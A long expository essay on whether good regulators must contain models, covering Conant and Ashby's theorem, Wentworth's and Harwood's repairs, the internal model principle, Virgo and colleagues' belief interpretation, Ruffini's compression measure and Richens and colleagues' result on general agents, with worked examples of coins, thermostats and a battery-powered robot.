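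Conant and Ashby's proof does not carry over to a loop, because their lemma holds fixed how often each state occurs. The battery robot's choices change those frequencies, since fetching can leave its battery low at the next decision and recharging cannot. A theorem about loops would have to account for the effect of choices on how often each state occurs.

### From the regulated variable to the whole world

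Seth (2015), in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, argues that a brain which keeps quantities such as blood sugar within safe limits must "instantiate a model" of the system it controls, which he takes to include the body, the environment and their interactions. *The Markov blankets of life* goes further and calls organisms "close to optimal models of their local surroundings".

Making S larger doesn't make the regulator's actions carry more information about it. Suppose the parts on the turntable also come in four colours, equally likely and unrelated to the angle. The system now has 12 states and an entropy of 3.58 bits. The rule that matches the angle is still optimal, and its actions still carry 1.58 bits about the part, none of them about colour. If we also add the weather outside the workshop to S, the regulator still counts as a model of the whole system, but its actions carry information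 about an even smaller share of it.

Seth anticipates part of this problem by allowing models that are only implicit. In the Watt governor, for example, spinning metal balls rise as a steam engine speeds up, which closes the throttle. The height of the balls tracks the engine's speed, and Seth accepts this as an implicit model. Seth suggests that explicit inference becomes worthwhile when one sensory signal can have many causes and one cause can produce many signals. This is a sensible engineering argument, but a regulator in that position usually cannot tell exactly which state the system is in, so the 1970 theorem does not apply in the cases where Seth expects explicit models to matter.

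### From the world to the self

Attention schema theory applies the idea to attention. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention to help control it, and that this model is what we call awareness. They compare it to the body schema, the brain's model of the body's configuration. If the body schema has the arm in the wrong place, the person's reach misses its target. Graziano and Webb use control theory to support the modest claim that such a model is useful.

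*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) makes a stronger claim. Its main reason for adding a higher-order filter to a neural network's attention is that "a good controller contains a model of the item being controlled", and it cites Conant and Ashby for this. Here the item being controlled is part of the agent.

The theorem can be applied this way if we let S be the state of attention and R the signals of whatever controls it, even if both are in the same brain. It then implies that the signals of the simplest optimal controller are a function of the state of attention. Those signals need not describe attention or predict what it will do next, and the theorem does not imply that the controller has a model of itself. The fit is also poor because Graziano and Webb need the schema to be simplified and sometimes wrong to explain cases in which awareness does not match attention, whereas the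 regulator in the theorem responds to the exact state. These are inferences from the 1970 proof, and they leave open whether brains have an attention schema.

*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) reports the appeal to Conant and Ashby in weaker terms, saying that control "can benefit from" an internal model. It also points out that even if a model of attention helps to control attention, the model's contents would not necessarily produce everything a theory of consciousness has to explain.

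### Motivation or proof?

A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* worried that people might be citing the theorem because they believed its title without checking the proof. One defence is that many cite it as the source of an idea and don't rely on the proof.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls the spirit of the 1970 good regulator paper inspirational, but sees no immediate use for the theorem in studying neural networks because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) likewise describes attention schema theory as "inspired by" model-based control, and treats the need for a schema as something to test. In an earlier experiment, an agent trained to catch a ball with a paddle in a noisy environment needed a schema to learn to control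 its attention. The 2024 study investigated when an agent would develop a schema that wasn't built in. There would have been much less to investigate if the theorem had already shown that every good controller contains a model.

The defence also works for Graziano and Webb, who claim only usefulness, and for *The Markov blankets of life*, which claims only consistency. Seth is a mixed case, who describes Conant and Ashby as "attempting to formally show" their result but then uses it as a requirement. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* states the theorem as a general law, but its experiments compare five ways of relating attention to its control, and their results don't depend on the law. Alicea and colleagues set out to recast the theorem for modern AI, so their feedback and self-evaluation can count as proposals, but their restatement of what Conant and Ashby showed cannot.

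It does not excuse Conant and Ashby's corollary about the brain, which they present as a consequence of their proof, or Zhuravlev, who uses the existence of internal models as a step in a derivation. Chin and colleagues also use the theorem as a premise, but their framework could work without it. They could argue that a good model usually helps a decision-maker, and leave open whether control is possible without one.

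## Can the good regulator theorem be repaired?

Virgo and colleagues repair the 1970 theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as holding beliefs about its environment. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth instead changes the regulator's situation step by step until the regulator has to store something that better deserves the name "model".

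### Acting on evidence

In the first step, the regulator sees only some evidence X, which usually leaves the state S uncertain. The evidence determines the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probability of each state given X. For example, when the turntable's faulty sensor reads 120°, the posterior is 0.9 for 120° and 0.05 for each of the other two positions.

The second step replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility. Utility is a number that scores each outcome, and expected utility is its average, weighted by probability. If the regulator sees evidence x and takes action r, its expected utility is

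Σₛ P(s | x) U(r, s),

where U(r, s) is the average utility of taking r in state s. The evidence enters this sum only through the posterior. Two pieces of evidence with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator gains nothing by responding to them differently. Wentworth concludes that an optimal regulator without needless variation behaves as if it first calculated the posterior, then threw the evidence away and chose its action from the posterior alone.

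This removes two of the 1970 theorem's defects. The theorem now covers regulators with bad sensors, and a hunter who misses every time no longer counts as a good regulator. But the machine that drops every part into the jig still satisfies the theorem, because a constant action is also a function of the posterior.

Wentworth wasn't sure that the result would hold for entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can find the best action for each piece of evidence separately, but one that minimises entropy cannot. Suppose the turntable's faulty sensor displays each reading in red or green at random, regardless of the part. The regulator could aim for 0° after a red reading and 120° after a green one. Aiming for the same angle after both colours, whichever of the two it is, gives an outcome entropy of about 0.57 bits. Switching angles by colour gives about 1.24 bits, because most parts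 are then split between two angles.

Harwood settled the question in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. There, the regulator may see only part of the state, such as the first five bits of ten, and chance can affect the outcome even when the state and the action are fixed. A regulator that minimises outcome entropy without needless complexity still responds differently to two pieces of evidence only if they lead to different posteriors. The proof again uses the concavity of entropy. On the turntable, the regulator with two targets produces a mixture of two outcome distributions, and using one of the targets for both colours always gives lower entropy than the mixture.

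### A memory that comes before the task

The results so far concern only the regulator's inputs and outputs, so they don't require it to contain anything. The third step leads to a result that Harwood says people call the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. The regulator first receives evidence X and keeps only a summary of it, M. A second input, Y, then determines which of many tasks the regulator faces, and it must choose its action using only M and Y.

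Wentworth assumes that the regulator maximises expected utility, and that M carries as little information as it can without making the regulator perform worse. The tasks must also be sufficiently varied. For any two pieces of evidence with different posteriors, there must be at least one task in which the best action differs. Under these conditions, for any two pieces of evidence x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

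The best memory is therefore equivalent to the posterior, up to a relabelling of its states.

If x and x′ have the same posterior, every task has the same best action after either, so a memory that distinguished them would store unneeded information. The requirement that M be as small as possible rules this out. If the posteriors differ, then in some task the best action after x is not the best action after x′. A regulator that merged the two could not match its action to each, and would do worse than necessary after at least one. Wentworth also assumes that there is only one optimal policy, but says this merely simplifies the proof.

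One easy way to construct a sufficiently varied set of tasks is to offer bets on every state at all possible odds. An older theory of comparing sources of information, which *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) traces to two papers by Blackwell from 1951 and 1953, is also relevant. More information never hurts an agent that updates by Bayes' law, and it strictly helps in at least one decision problem. A memory that discards information about the state will therefore be a handicap in some conceivable task, though whether a given regulator ever faces that task is an empirical question.

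### A coin of unknown bias

In an invented example, someone draws a coin from a box in which half the coins land heads with probability 3/4 and the other half with probability 1/4. The state S is which kind of coin it is, and the evidence X is the result of three tosses. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so HHT, HTH and THH all give odds of 3 to 1, or a posterior probability of 0.75.

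After the tosses, the regulator learns which bet it faces. It can take a ticket that wins if the coin favours heads, or enter a lottery that wins with probability λ. It should take the ticket whenever its posterior probability that the coin favours heads is above λ.

| Tosses | Posterior that the coin favours heads | Best choice if λ = 0.1 | Best choice if λ = 0.5 | Best choice if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
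| HHH | 0.964 | ticket | ticket | ticket |
| HHT, HTH, THH | 0.75 | ticket | ticket | lottery |
| HTT, THT, TTH | 0.25 | ticket | lottery | lottery |
| TTT | 0.036 | lottery | lottery | lottery |

If λ is always 0.5, the regulator needs to remember only whether most of the tosses came up heads, which takes one bit. If λ can also be 0.1 or 0.9, every row of the table requires a different set of choices, so M needs four states. These carry about 1.99 bits, compared with about 2.88 bits for recording the exact sequence. With more tosses there are more possible posteriors, some of them closer together, so a few fixed values of λ would not distinguish every pair, but bets at all odds do.

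M can merge sequences even when their counts of heads and tails differ. If the number of tosses varies, a single head and the sequence HHT both give odds of 3 to 1, so M merges them.

What a regulator must remember also depends on what it bets on. Suppose the box contains fair coins too, and the evidence is a note from someone who has examined the coin. The note says either that the coin is fair or that it is biased, with both directions equally likely. Either way, the next toss comes up heads with probability 0.5, so the regulator doesn't need to distinguish the two notes to bet optimally on that toss, whatever the odds. A bet on two heads in a row can require it to distinguish them, because the probability is 0.25 for the fair coin and about 0.31 for the biased one. A regulator that bets only on the next toss can therefore be optimal at all odds without remembering the whole posterior.

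Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". This is too strong if it means that the probabilities can be read off M. If the coins in the original box instead landed heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, the posterior after HHT would fall from 0.75 to 0.6, but M would still have the same four states and merge the same sequences. The regulator would use those states differently, since after HHT it should now switch to the lottery once λ passes 0.6. The posterior can therefore be recovered from the regulator's choices across many bets, but not from M alone. The regulator has an implicit model of the coin, in the sense introduced earlier. It could implement that model as a list of four cut-offs, without storing the probability of heads for either kind of coin or applying Bayes' law.

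### What fails without each condition

If M need not be small, the regulator can store all three tosses in order and still bet perfectly. Its memory then contains enough to work out the posterior, but so does a video of the tosses, and few people would call a video a model of the coin's bias. Requiring a small memory makes the regulator discard the order of the tosses and keep only what bears on the coin's bias. An engineer can impose this requirement by penalizing memory use, but a system with spare memory has no such reason to compress.

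If the tasks vary too little, M can shrink to the answer to a single question, as it does when λ is always 0.5. More generally, when every task depends on only one feature of the state, M needs only the posterior for that feature. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, had already proposed this kind of memory for control systems that process streams such as video. They noted that such a memory is generally much simpler than the distribution a classical Bayesian filter maintains.

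*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports a similar tendency in networks trained to act in several partially observable environments. During training, the networks' internal states came to carry more information about the correct beliefs for task-relevant variables and less about those for irrelevant ones. This fits the theorem's account of why a memory keeps some information and loses the rest. But measuring how much information two variables share cannot establish that a network stores exactly the posterior, and the theorem doesn't predict that training will find the smallest adequate memory.

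The order in which information arrives also matters. If Y comes before X, the regulator can work out its action as soon as it sees the tosses and store only that action. If X and Y arrive together and the regulator acts at once, it need not store anything. The theorem therefore depends on a memory that holds information from the evidence until the task arrives, and anyone applying the theorem to a brain or a network must first identify such a memory.

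The theorem also requires exact optimality, so it does not apply to a regulator that is only nearly optimal. On the bet with λ = 0.9, a regulator that remembers only which side came up more often always enters the lottery and wins with probability 0.9. A regulator that also recognises HHH wins with probability 0.914, so the cruder one has a regret of only about 0.015.

Nayebi proves a result for regulators that fall short of the optimum, which implies that a regulator incurs a definite amount of regret if its memory merges two histories that call for opposite and confident bets. Suppose the regulator must guess which way the coin leans, and its memory merges HHH with TTH. Guessing "heads" every time is right with probability 0.964 after HHH but only 0.25 after TTH, where "tails" would be right with probability 0.75. Regret here is the shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable probability,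 so it is 0 after HHH and 2/3 after TTH. The average is 1/3, and no other way of guessing from the merged memory does better. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have zero regret on the same tests, and neither memory makes distinctions beyond those the confident bets require, their memories agree up to relabelling. These even-odds guesses do not separate HHH from HHT, because both call for "heads", so they recover less of the posterior than bets at many odds.

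### Do the repairs cover feedback?

The 1970 setup leaves out thermostats, which measure the outcome they regulate. Commenting on Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway objected that the setup leaves out every control system that senses the variable it controls. According to a comment on Harwood's generalisation, giving the regulator partial evidence does not solve the problem.

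Harwood replied to Kennaway that the kind of causal diagram used to state the theorem cannot contain loops, but that joining copies of the diagram, one for each time step, can represent feedback. Kennaway objected that a room thermostat has no time steps and that the chain of copies has no end. A further comment pointed out that the chain still needs an arrow from each outcome to the regulator's next action. Another commenter defended the use of time steps, arguing that heat takes minutes to reach the sensor, so steps much shorter than that delay would lose nothing important.

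Unrolling helps only up to a point, and neither Harwood nor Kennaway spells out where that point is. If we hold everything before one step of the chain fixed, the latest temperature reading is the evidence X, the present condition of the room is S, and Wentworth's second step applies. An optimal regulator for that step, without needless variation, responds to the reading only through the posterior it gives for S. But like the 1970 proof, the repaired theorem leaves out the effect of each action on later states, so it does not show what a controller needs to run the whole loop well. For systems that change continuously, Harwood refers readers to the internal model principle, a separate result in control theory.

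### What the memory is about

M models the hidden state behind the evidence, such as which kind of coin someone drew. The regulator itself is part of that state only if some task's payoff depends on the regulator. Wentworth does not discuss self-models, but the theorem's conditions show when a regulator would need one.

Suppose the workshop robot makes the bets, and its evidence also includes a record of how many times its gripper dropped a part in the last three pickups. A worn gripper drops parts more often than a sound one, and whether the gripper is worn is independent of the coin. If every task concerns only the coin, the smallest memory discards the drop record, so the theorem requires the robot to forget evidence about its own body.

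The bets could also cover whether the robot can carry a part to the bench without dropping it. The state of the gripper would then affect the payoff, so S would have to include it. With bets at enough different odds on every combination of coin and gripper, M must distinguish the four possible numbers of drops as well as the four possible numbers of heads, which takes 16 states instead of four. In this case the theorem does show that an optimal regulator must hold information about its own body and abilities.

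If S included the regulator's future choices, the posterior P(S | X) would change with the policy, so including them would fail for the same reason as in the 1970 proof. Wentworth sets such cases aside, saying that the setup involves no "decision-theoretic funny business".

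## Must a feedback controller contain a model?

The 1970 theorem and its repairs do not cover feedback. In the mid-1970s, the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published a theorem that does, the internal model principle. It applies to controllers that hold a quantity exactly on target despite an outside disturbance, and keep doing so after small changes in the system they control. Such a controller must contain a part that can reproduce the disturbance on its own.

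Few real controllers are that exact, and many simple machines regulate well without any obvious model. Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers those machines too, but it uses a much weaker definition of "model".

### An integrator as a model of a constant push

Suppose a workshop robot must hold its arm in a fixed position while a load pushes on it. Let x be the arm's distance from that position, d the push, and u the force from the motor. A spring pulls the arm back, so

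x′ = −x + u + d,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The example is invented, and d = 1 at all times.

A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the error. With u = −9x, the equation becomes x′ = −10x + 1, and the arm settles at x = 0.1. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 cuts the error to 0.01. No gain removes the error entirely, because this controller pushes only while there is an error. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes this as a general limit of error feedback, which by itself can shrink the final error only by using high gain.

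Now add an integrator, a variable w that accumulates the error:

u = −9x − w, with w′ = 9x.

While x is positive, w grows and the motor pushes back harder. The arm settles at x = 0 with w = 1, so the integrator supplies the whole correction. Once the error is gone, the integrator follows the rule w′ = 0, which is the same rule a constant push follows, d′ = 0. In this sense the integrator is a model of the disturbance.

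To see why the controller needs such a part, suppose the arm stays exactly on target. Then x′ = 0, so u must equal −d. But the controller's only input is x, which is now 0 whatever the load does, so the controller must generate −d by itself.

A fixed setting of −1 would do this for the present load, but not if the motor weakened slightly. Suppose the motor delivers only 80 per cent of the force the controller commands, so that x′ = −x + 0.8u + d. With u = −9x − 1, the arm settles at about 0.024. With the integrator, w rises to 1.25 and the error returns to 0. To stay on target across a range of motor strengths, the controller must be able to hold different constant values, and a part that holds whatever value it last reached is an integrator.

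If the motor were perfect, a controller with a sensor that measured the push d directly could set u = −d and would not need the integrator. The regulator in the 1970 proof has a similar advantage because it can respond to the exact state. But with the worn motor, u = −d leaves an error of 0.2. Under Wonham's stronger version of the principle, regulation that stays perfect despite such changes requires both error feedback and an internal model.

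Other disturbances need other models. The next table shows how the same controller, with its single integrator, copes with three kinds of push.

| Push | Rule it follows | Error with one integrator | What removes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant, d = 1 | d′ = 0 | 0 | one integrator |
| growing, d = t | d″ = 0 | 0.11 | two integrators in series |
| oscillating, d = sin t | d″ = −d | swings of about ±0.08 | an oscillator of the same frequency |

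The model covers only the rule that generates the push. The integrator contains no information about the spring, and if the spring became twice as stiff, the same controller would still bring the error to 0.

The integrator also does not model the controller or the robot's body. With the worn motor, w settles at 1.25, but it would settle at the same value if the motor were sound and the load pushed with a force of 1.25. The controller corrects for a weakness in the robot's own body without distinguishing it from a heavier load. This conclusion follows from the equations but does not appear in the sources discussed here.

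### What the principle assumes

The original principle applies to linear systems, such as the robot arm. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, versions for nonlinear systems need further assumptions and often hold only near the intended operating conditions. Wonham's 2018 version avoids equations of motion altogether. It divides the world into a source of disturbances or reference signals (the exosystem), the thing under control (the plant) and the controller, each with a finite set of states. It then makes four assumptions:

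- Wherever the system starts, it settles into a pattern in which the exosystem's state determines the states of the plant and the controller.
- In that pattern, regulation is perfect.
- While regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- The sequence of controller states is enough to identify the exosystem's state.

The proof is short. Suppose two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state. Because the controller runs by itself while on target, it would pass through the same sequence of states in both cases. That sequence could not identify the exosystem's state, which contradicts the last assumption. Each exosystem state must therefore have its own controller state, and the two must change together. Unlike the mapping in the 1970 theorem, this one merges no states, so a controller that always stays in one state cannot model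 a changing disturbance.

Much of that conclusion comes from the assumption that the controller's states identify the exosystem's state. The forum post *The Internal Model Principle* suggests treating this assumption as a rule for labelling states. Suppose a press next door shakes the robot's bench in a cycle of four beats, pushing it left on beats 1 and 3 and right on beats 2 and 4. A controller that alternates between two states can cancel the shaking, but its states would be the same whether the press started on beat 1 or beat 3, so the assumption fails. If we merge beats 1 and 3 into "left" and beats 2 and 4 into "right", the principle applies, because we have removed the distinctions that make no difference to the controller.

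Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, object to two of the other assumptions. They find it hard to justify assuming that the exosystem's state eventually determines everything else. They also point out that many controllers never run by themselves. If the target is a range and noise keeps pushing the system towards the edge of that range, the controller must keep reacting even while regulation succeeds. The robot arm avoids this problem only because its target is a single point and its sensor is perfect.

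Thobani argues that even the principle's stricter definition of a model is too permissive. The counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The terrain is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Each ground height gives the spring a different length, so the spring's state identifies the height. Regulation counts as perfect on level ground, where the spring's length doesn't change. The spring therefore meets both criteria for an internal model, although it makes no predictions about the terrain.

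*The Internal Model Principle* examines whether the principle could serve as a selection theorem. The principle would need several changes, because a theorem about capable agents should cover controllers that keep responding to their surroundings, allow for randomness, and explain how an agent gets from bad states to good ones. The principle's conclusion concerns only what happens once the system is on target.

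Such a theorem should also require a causal link between the model and the world. Suppose a metronome on the shelf happens to tick in time with the press, and "good" means that the two are in step. The post's version of the assumptions requires only that a system in a good state stay in good states, so the metronome counts as a model of the press, even though it would keep ticking if someone switched the press off. Wonham's version excludes this case, because a metronome that starts out of step never falls into step. But it would still allow some passive objects whose state happens to follow the world's.

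### Beliefs that ignore the evidence

Baltieri and colleagues connect the principle to Bayesian reasoning. For each controller state, they take the set of system states that can occur with it and interpret that set as the controller's belief. In the press example, one controller state occurs with beats 1 and 3, and the other with beats 2 and 4. When the controller moves from the first state to the second, its belief changes from "1 or 3" to "2 or 4", as it should. Baltieri and colleagues call these beliefs possibilistic because they list possibilities without assigning probabilities.

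This reasoning is odd because observations never affect the beliefs. While the system is on target, the controller receives no input that matters, so it can only carry its old belief forward. The beliefs for different controller states also never overlap, since every system state contains exactly one controller state. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the principle's notion of a model is a special case of a broader Bayesian one. They also stress that the model is a relation between an outside theorist's descriptions of two systems, and need not be a separate mechanism inside the controller.

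Without assuming that the exosystem's state determines everything else, they also prove that the controller models the full system, which includes the exosystem, the plant and the controller itself. But the controller models itself only in a trivial sense, because the map from the full system to the controller reads off the controller's state and discards everything else.

The same proof would work for any part of a system that runs by itself, including the metronome. Baltieri and colleagues do call a model trivial if the two parts evolve independently and the state of one gives no information about the other. They don't claim their result gives the controller a self-model in any richer sense.

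### Machines with no obvious model

The simplest thermostat turns a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. It contains no integrator, and the temperature keeps swinging around the target. This is good enough for most homes, but *The Algorithmic Regulator* points out that it is not the exact regulation that the internal model principle concerns.

Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles that were even simpler. One has a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, which steers the vehicle left, towards the light. The vehicle contains only two sensors, two motors and some wire.

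Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that controlled agents in simple tasks, such as catching circles and avoiding diamonds. He explained the agents' behaviour through the combined dynamics of network, body and surroundings, without assuming that the network stored a model. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots out of layers of simple reactions, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central map. He argued that a robot can often sense the world directly instead of consulting an internal model.

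Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's and Beer's machines as apparent counterexamples to the claim that every good regulator is a model. These machines don't contradict the internal model principle, because none of them regulates anything perfectly in the sense the principle requires. But they do show that useful control does not always need a separate component that simulates the world.

### Reading beliefs off a regulator

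The theorem of Virgo and colleagues applies to all such machines, at least when one can describe them as deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. As before, r(x) is the agent's action in internal state x, and u(x, s) is its next state after the sensor signal s. A function e takes the present environment state y and the agent's action, and gives the next environment state y′ and the signal s. Together, agent and environment form one system, which moves as follows:

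(x, y) → (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

An observer then chooses a good set G, the set of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G has a nonempty subset R, called a regulating set, that is forward-closed, meaning that a system that starts in R never leaves it. This standard is low because the agent need only succeed from one starting point and need not recover if something pushes the system out of R.

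The observer can now read off the agent's beliefs and goals:

ψ(x) = the set of all y for which (x, y) is in R,

φ(x) = the set of all y for which (x, y) is in G.

ψ(x) is still the agent's belief in state x, and φ(x) is the set of environment states that meet its goal. Virgo and colleagues prove that R is a regulating set exactly when these beliefs update consistently, at least one of them is non-empty, and every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x). So any agent that regulates successfully can be described as believing that its goal is met and updating that belief correctly.

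Most of the proof is translation from one description into the other. Suppose the agent is in state x and its belief allows the true environment state y, so (x, y) is in R. Because R is forward-closed, the next pair is also in R, which means the new belief allows the new environment state. This holds for every y in the old belief, so the beliefs update consistently. The argument also works in reverse. The other two conditions restate that R is non-empty and lies inside G.

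A hypothetical thermostat has two states, "on" and "off", and should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater on if the reading is 19 or below, turns it off if the reading is 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone.

| Heater now | Room now | Room next | Heater next |
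|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |

The four pairs in the first two columns lead only to one another, so they form a regulating set. The observer interprets "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. When the heater is on and the thermostat reads 20, a careful reasoner would know the temperature exactly. The thermostat stays on, which corresponds to the vaguer belief "19 or 20", but the definition permits this loss of information.

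Now suppose someone unplugs the heater on a mild day, and the room drifts from 19 to 21 degrees and back by itself. The thermostat keeps switching states, but this no longer affects the room. Every combination of thermostat state and room state now stays inside the good set, so the observer can put them all into R. Both thermostat states then stand for the same belief, that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The belief is true and updates consistently, but it never changes, whatever the thermostat reads.

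The observer could also pick a smaller regulating set in the same room. Once the thermostat has taken a few readings, "on" occurs only when the room is at 19 or rising through 20, and "off" only when it is at 21 or falling through 20. Those combinations form a regulating set that gives the thermostat informative beliefs again, so whether its model is trivial depends partly on the observer's choice of R. The beliefs are also accurate, although the unplugged thermostat isn't regulating anything.

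Virgo and colleagues accept such cases and resolve the apparent counterexamples by allowing that some models are trivial. They put a doorstop at one extreme and a detective, whose beliefs about a case change with each clue, at the other. Most simple robots fall in between. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to design a regulator by building a model first. If even a doorstop has a model, the theorem gives an engineer no reason to start with one.

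The theorem is also weaker than its name suggests because it doesn't show that competence produces a model where there was none before. Virgo and colleagues do not discuss this limitation. The set of all possible pairs (x, y) is always forward-closed, since the system can never leave it. An observer can therefore credit any agent, however incompetent, with the belief that the environment is in some state or other, and this belief always updates consistently. Even a thermostat wired backwards has a model in this sense. Good regulation adds only that the beliefs can be specific enough to guarantee the goal.

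### Regulating oneself, modelling the world

Because G is a set of pairs, the observer can define success by the agent's own state as well as the environment's. The theorem therefore covers both a thermostat, which regulates a room, and an animal, which mainly regulates variables inside its own body. In both cases, the beliefs are about the environment. Virgo and colleagues draw the informal corollary that every system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment.

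For example, suppose we count the battery as part of the workshop robot, and the charger has power only on every second step. When the battery is full, the robot fetches a part, which leaves the battery low. When the battery is low, the robot docks at the charger, which fills the battery if the power is on and leaves it flat if the power is off. The only requirement for success is that the battery is never flat.

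If the robot starts with a low battery while the power is on, its battery will always be low when the power is on and full when the power is off. These two combinations form a regulating set. The observer interprets a full battery as the belief that the charger is currently off, and a low battery as the belief that it is on. If the robot instead starts with a full battery while the power is on, its battery runs out after two steps. Success is defined only in terms of the robot's own battery, but the beliefs are entirely about the charger.

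Even here, the theorem doesn't imply that the robot has a self-model. The observer reads the robot's beliefs from its internal state, which includes the battery level, so those beliefs are not about the battery. If the observer followed Sutton and Barto and counted the battery as part of the environment, the robot's beliefs could include it, but they would still leave out whatever remained inside the agent. Under this definition, then, an agent can regulate something internal without having beliefs about it.

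### Regulation as compression

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Giulio Ruffini takes a different approach, with no good set and no target. It starts from K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string x. A string of a thousand zeros has a very short program, whereas the shortest program for a thousand random coin tosses is usually about as long as the string. To test a regulator, we record some output of the world with the regulator switched off and again with it switched on, and calculate

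Δ = K(output when off) − K(output when on).

The regulator counts as good if Δ is positive, meaning that it makes the output simpler to describe. Let W and R now stand for programs that describe the world and the regulator. The regulator contains a model if the two programs share information:

M(W : R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0.

Ruffini measures how much a regulator models the world by the number of bits saved by describing the two together. This measure does not require the regulator to copy any part of the world's dynamics, so an ordinary on/off thermostat can qualify, even though the internal model principle excludes it. Ruffini says the thermostat contains a very compressed model of facts such as that heating raises the temperature and that the weather changes slowly.

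The main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of any particular pair of programs, given the output x that we observed with the regulator on:

P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W : R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that a regulator which makes the output much simpler very probably shares information with the world.

Before seeing any data, we give every program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. We then discard the programs that don't produce the observed output and rescale the weights of the rest. "Probably" here refers to these final weights, which are how strongly someone with this preference for short programs should believe each explanation of a single run. The theorem gives no information about what fraction of real thermostats, animals or neural networks contain models.

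The limit also applies to only one pair of programs at a time. Ruffini goes on to claim that all the explanations with little shared information are improbable even taken together, but there may be very many of them, and their small probabilities can add up to a large one.

A more basic difficulty, which the paper does not raise, is that Δ can be large even when the regulator shares little information with the world. Suppose a radio produces 1,000 bits of static that no program can compress, and a regulator silences it by holding down the mute button. The output becomes 1,000 zeros, so Δ is close to 1,000. But the regulator's program is only a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits with the world.

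A regulator that stores all the static and cancels it bit by bit produces the same silence as the mute button, but it shares about 1,000 bits with the world. In both cases, a joint description of world and regulator takes about 1,000 bits, because it has to include the static once. Since the weights depend only on length, the two explanations are about equally probable. The theorem's upper limit is tiny for the mute button and close to 1 or above for the stored static, but a high upper limit is not evidence that the regulator stores the static.

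A large Δ therefore doesn't show that a regulator shares much information with the world. Ruffini does state that if we already know the world and the regulator are each complicated, and their combined output is simple, then they probably share a lot of information. The mute button doesn't meet these conditions because it is simple.

The published version of *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026) adds some practical limits. No algorithm can calculate K exactly, so an experimenter has to estimate it with ordinary compression software. The theorem also provides no method for designing a controller. A researcher looking for regulators in a biological or social system must first propose a boundary between the regulator and its world. The shared information M concerns only the world's side of that boundary, so information about the robot's battery counts only if the battery is outside the regulator,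 as in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues.

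## Must an agent that can pursue many goals know how its world works?

An on/off thermostat can do its one job well with very little information about its surroundings. Intuitively, an agent that can reach many different goals in the same surroundings needs more. Richens and colleagues formalize this intuition by proving that if an agent performs nearly as well as possible on a rich enough set of goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

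### Goals made of steps and alternatives

The theorem assumes at least two actions and a finite, fully observed environment with fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached. The battery robot's workshop meets these conditions. Its states can all be reached because repeated fetching drains the battery from high to low and then to flat, and a rescue returns it to high.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or to take a particular action, now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, which require the agent to achieve several simple goals in order, and sets of alternatives, which require it to complete any one of several sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal with alternatives is the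 number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

An agent is any rule that takes the goal and the history so far and returns one action, without randomising. It counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success.

So δ, which Richens and colleagues call the failure rate, is an upper limit on the agent's regret across all these goals. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

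### Reading a probability off a choice

Suppose an observer wants to know how often a fetch on a low battery leaves the robot flat. The true figure is 0.4, but the observer doesn't know it. The robot starts with a high battery, and the observer gives it a goal with two alternatives, both about the first ten fetches it makes on a low battery:

- fetch now, and then go flat on at most k of the ten
- recharge now, and then go flat on more than k of the ten

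Whichever action the robot takes first, it can still run its battery down to low and begin the ten fetches. The first action matters only because it commits the robot to one alternative.

The robot cannot control how many of the ten fetches leave its battery flat. It can only get back to a low battery each time and fetch again, so the number follows a binomial distribution, and the best policy is to choose whichever alternative is more likely.

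| k | Probability that at most k go flat | Probability that more than k go flat | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.954 | recharge |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.833 | recharge |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.618 | recharge |
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.367 | fetch |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.166 | fetch |

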